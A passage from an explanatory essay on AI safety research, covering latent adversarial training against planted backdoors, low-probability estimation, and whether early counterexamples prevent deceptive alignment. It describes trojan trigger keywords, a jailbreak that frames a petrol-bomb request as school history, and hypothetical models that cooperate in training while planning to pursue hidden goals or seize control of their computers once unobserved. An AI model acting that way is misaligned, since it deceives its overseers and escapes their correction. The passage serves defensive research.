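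Related research tries to estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for one to occur. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares methods for doing this for a single output token. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the bias. Another extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Ordinary testing would need about three billion clean answers to establish that a model misbehaves on no more than one input in a billion. A good estimator could need far fewer. ARC regards the technique as a possible defence against deception, although the experiments use a deliberately simple setting.

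### Searching over activations

Latent adversarial training also does not need a real input. It changes the model's activations directly to try to trigger the bad behaviour without the cue. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed it as a defence against deception. If some activation in a model represents "I have seen the factors", an adversary might be able to raise it without knowing the factors.

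To write the objective, divide the network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an output. The correct output is $y_i$, the loss $L$ measures the error, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both parts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use

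$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the formula for adversarial images, but the change $\delta_i$ is applied to the activations instead of the pixels. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The adversary searches for the change that makes the correct answer least likely, so researchers don't need to know what the bad behaviour would be.

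Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, in which the adversary aims for a particular bad output $\tilde y_i$. It chooses $\delta_i$ to minimize $L(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\tilde y_i)$. One training step looks like this:

1. Take a prompt, a good reply and a bad reply, such as a refusal to help with a crime and an answer that does help.
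2. Run the model on the prompt and add a small change to its activations at four layers spread evenly through the network. Change only the activations for the words of the prompt, not those for the reply.
3. Adjust the changes repeatedly in the direction that makes the bad reply more likely. Whenever a change exceeds the limit for its layer, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Hold the changes fixed and update the model's parameters so that it prefers the good reply in spite of them.

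To keep the model useful, Sheshadri and colleagues also train it on ordinary harmless conversations between these steps, or penalize it for drifting from its original answers in those conversations.

### Activations without inputs, and inputs out of reach

The adversary can produce activations that no real input would cause and miss others that a real input would. For example, suppose $f$ turns a single number $x$ into the pair of activations $(x, 2x)$, so every real input gives a point on one line. The training input $x=1$ gives (1, 2), and the adversary may move this point by a distance of at most 1.

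The adversary could move the point from (1, 2) to (1, 3). No input produces (1, 3), because the second activation is always twice the first. If the model misbehaves there, training corrects a failure that no input could cause, and the model may lose some ordinary performance. Now suppose the cue for bad behaviour is $x=10$, which gives (10, 20). That point is about 20 away from (1, 2), far beyond the limit, so the adversary never reaches it and the bad behaviour can survive however good the search is.

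Raising the limit to 21 would bring the cue within reach but also admit a huge number of impossible points. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the size of the change, and their results were sensitive to the choice of layer. They did limit each activation to the range that occurred in the current batch of examples. This excludes some impossible points, but also any cue that produces unusually large activations.

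Impossible activations are also why the method might work at all. Casper and colleagues think the extra freedom lets it reach failures that no available input would reveal. In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary's best activations may match no real prompt and still trigger the same harmful computation as the number's real factors would. This depends on how the model represents the cue, which nobody can verify for a cue they don't know about.

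Latent training against an ordinary proxy goal raises a different problem, because the target output $y_i$ stays the same while the activations change. Suppose a change makes the mouse in the cheese maze react as if the cheese had moved from the corner to the middle. The right action would then be to go to the middle, but the target is still the corner. The mouse would learn to ignore the apparent position of the cheese, which is the mistake the designers want to correct. The method is much better suited to removing behaviour that is wrong in every situation, such as sabotage, than to correcting goals for which the right action depends on the situation.

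### What latent training achieved

Casper and colleagues planted hidden behaviours, called trojans, in three kinds of model. They trained the models on data that contained none of the trojans' triggers, using latent attacks, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For the language tasks, ordinary adversarial training meant changing the numerical representations of the input words.

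In an image classifier, latent training gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness. When the triggers were small patches, its improvement over the starting model, on a measure that combines the two, was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. The advantage was only 1.5% when the triggers were natural features of the image, and about 1% for a text classifier trained on Ziegler and colleagues' injury data. In the language model Llama 2, latent training was better at removing trojans with one set of conversations and ordinary adversarial training was better with another, although the trojans were identical. Some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans.

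The targeted version produced much larger effects. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models in which other researchers had planted harmful behaviour triggered by secret keywords. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent attacks, and neither method had access to the keywords. The table shows the average reward model score for replies from four of the five models when the keyword was present. Higher scores mean safer replies.

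| Keyword | Before training | Preference training | With latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the planted behaviour, but adding latent attacks removed it. Adding the attacks lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

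Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem raised by Sleeper Agents. Their result is good evidence that training can remove a planted behaviour without using the trigger, at least in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But they knew roughly what the behaviour was, and they gave the adversary examples of harmful text to aim for. Someone worried about an unknown goal would have to guess what the model might do when it saw its cue. Training with untargeted attacks needs no such guess. In a separate comparison on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), it worked about as well as training with targeted attacks against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

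The main jailbreak experiment combined latent attacks with attacks on the word representations. When an attacker wrote the start of a harmful answer for Llama 3, the model completed it 49% of the time before this training, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after the combined training. On all but one measure, the combined training matched or beat a method that searches for hostile text when both were tested on Llama 2, and it used less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. The researchers still got past the defence by asking how to make a petrol bomb as part of a question about school history.

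Another of their experiments tested whether training had removed dangerous knowledge or just hidden it. After training a model to forget material on biology and hacking, they retrained it on only two of the forgotten examples, up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost test performance when the forgetting stage had not used latent attacks, and 60% when it had. If goals behave similarly, a proxy goal that seems to be gone might return after a little further training.

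In 2026, Hu and colleagues found a coverage gap in a closely related method that changes only the word representations. It left their model vulnerable to newly generated requests. Their experiment did not change activations deeper in the network, so it doesn't show how the 2024 methods would perform on current models. The result is consistent with the invented network, in which the search never gets far from the examples where it starts.

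### Stopping a proxy before it can hide

All these methods try to expose a model that is already deceptive. An alternative is to use counterexamples early enough to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model that has learned a proxy goal realizes it is in training and cooperates so that it can pursue that goal later.

Such a model needs four things. It must have goals, and they must extend beyond the current training episode, or there would be no point in waiting. It must also understand what its trainers want, and know that its behaviour in training affects how training changes it. The order in which these develop matters because a counterexample has a different effect on an openly proxy-seeking model than on a deceptive one:

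| What the model does | Reward in ordinary situations | Reward in counterexamples | After escaping oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the true goal | 1 | 1 | Pursues the true goal |
| Pursues the proxy openly | 1 | 0 | Pursues the proxy |
| Pursues the proxy but cooperates in training | 1 | 1 | Pursues the proxy |

A model that openly pursues the proxy loses reward in every counterexample, so training pushes it away from the proxy. If this goes on long enough before the model can plan beyond the episode, the model will have no proxy goal left to hide.

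Language models seem likely to understand what their trainers want before they develop long-term goals, which is the safe order. They first learn to predict a vast amount of text, which teaches them concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits. When training on tasks begins, the model already has a concept of what its trainers want and only needs to adopt it as a goal. Long-term goals should come later, because developers normally start with short tasks and each update improves performance only on the current batch. On that batch, a slightly longer horizon would raise the reward only if the model also understood its situation well enough to deceive, and that understanding would help it deceive only if it already had long-term goals.

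### Objections

The most direct objection is that a deceptive model also does well on counterexamples. In the table, it gets the same training rewards as a model with the true goal. Counterexamples therefore can't remove deception that already exists. But the argument is only that they prevent deception, so the objection succeeds only if a model can become deceptive before counterexamples have corrected its goal.

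A model could come to care about the future and learn about its own situation for reasons unrelated to deception. Caring about the future may simply be a natural way to generalize, since caring about an outcome only within the current episode takes an extra restriction. A language model learns about AI training by learning to predict text about it, and an assistant often needs to know that it is an AI system. Neither trait helps a model deceive without the other, so the usefulness of deception wouldn't lead training to develop them separately, but other causes could. Finished models can already recognize tests, though this doesn't show whether they gained that ability before or after their goals formed.

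A model can also work out what its trainers want and still pursue a different goal. When Mishra and colleagues always made option A correct in training, their model often worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. That training contained no counterexamples, so the result doesn't contradict the argument, but it shows that having a useful concept isn't enough. The counterexamples must also penalize the model for ignoring that concept. A small share of them may leave the proxy in place, and Brown and Young's experiments suggest that a goal learned early can persist.

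A deeper disagreement is about whether the necessary counterexamples exist. In the argument, their existence follows from deception. If a model holds back in training, it would otherwise have acted differently, so the situation where it holds back is a counterexample. This is right for a model that wants to do something forbidden in a situation it meets in training. But a model might want something that training never offers, such as permanent control over its own computers. It would then have nothing to hold back, and the proxy and the true goal would lead to the same behaviour in every training situation.

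A system that has learned a perfect proxy, one that matches the intended goal in every training situation, is not deceptive, but it is just as dangerous. Such a proxy can survive even a varied training set. For example, a system might press a button only when nobody can undo the result. If every training situation is safe, so that someone can always undo the result, no amount of variety will reveal this behavior.

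Designers also need examples that separate the true goal from every rival goal, including rivals they haven't thought of. In the flight example from the first section, a choice that ruled out one wrong set of weights did not rule out another. A regret-maximizing search can find the next counterexample without a list of rivals, but only among situations that its generator can produce and its designers can score. Early training can therefore use all the available counterexamples before a model is able to deceive, but it can't supply those that depend on unknown factors or on real power.

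An experiment could test the timing part of the argument. Researchers could teach several copies of a model the facts about their training at the same point, and give some copies a set of counterexamples before that point and the others the same set after it. If the argument is right, the copies that got the counterexamples later should, more often than the others, behave well when they believe they are in training and pursue the proxy when they believe they are not.
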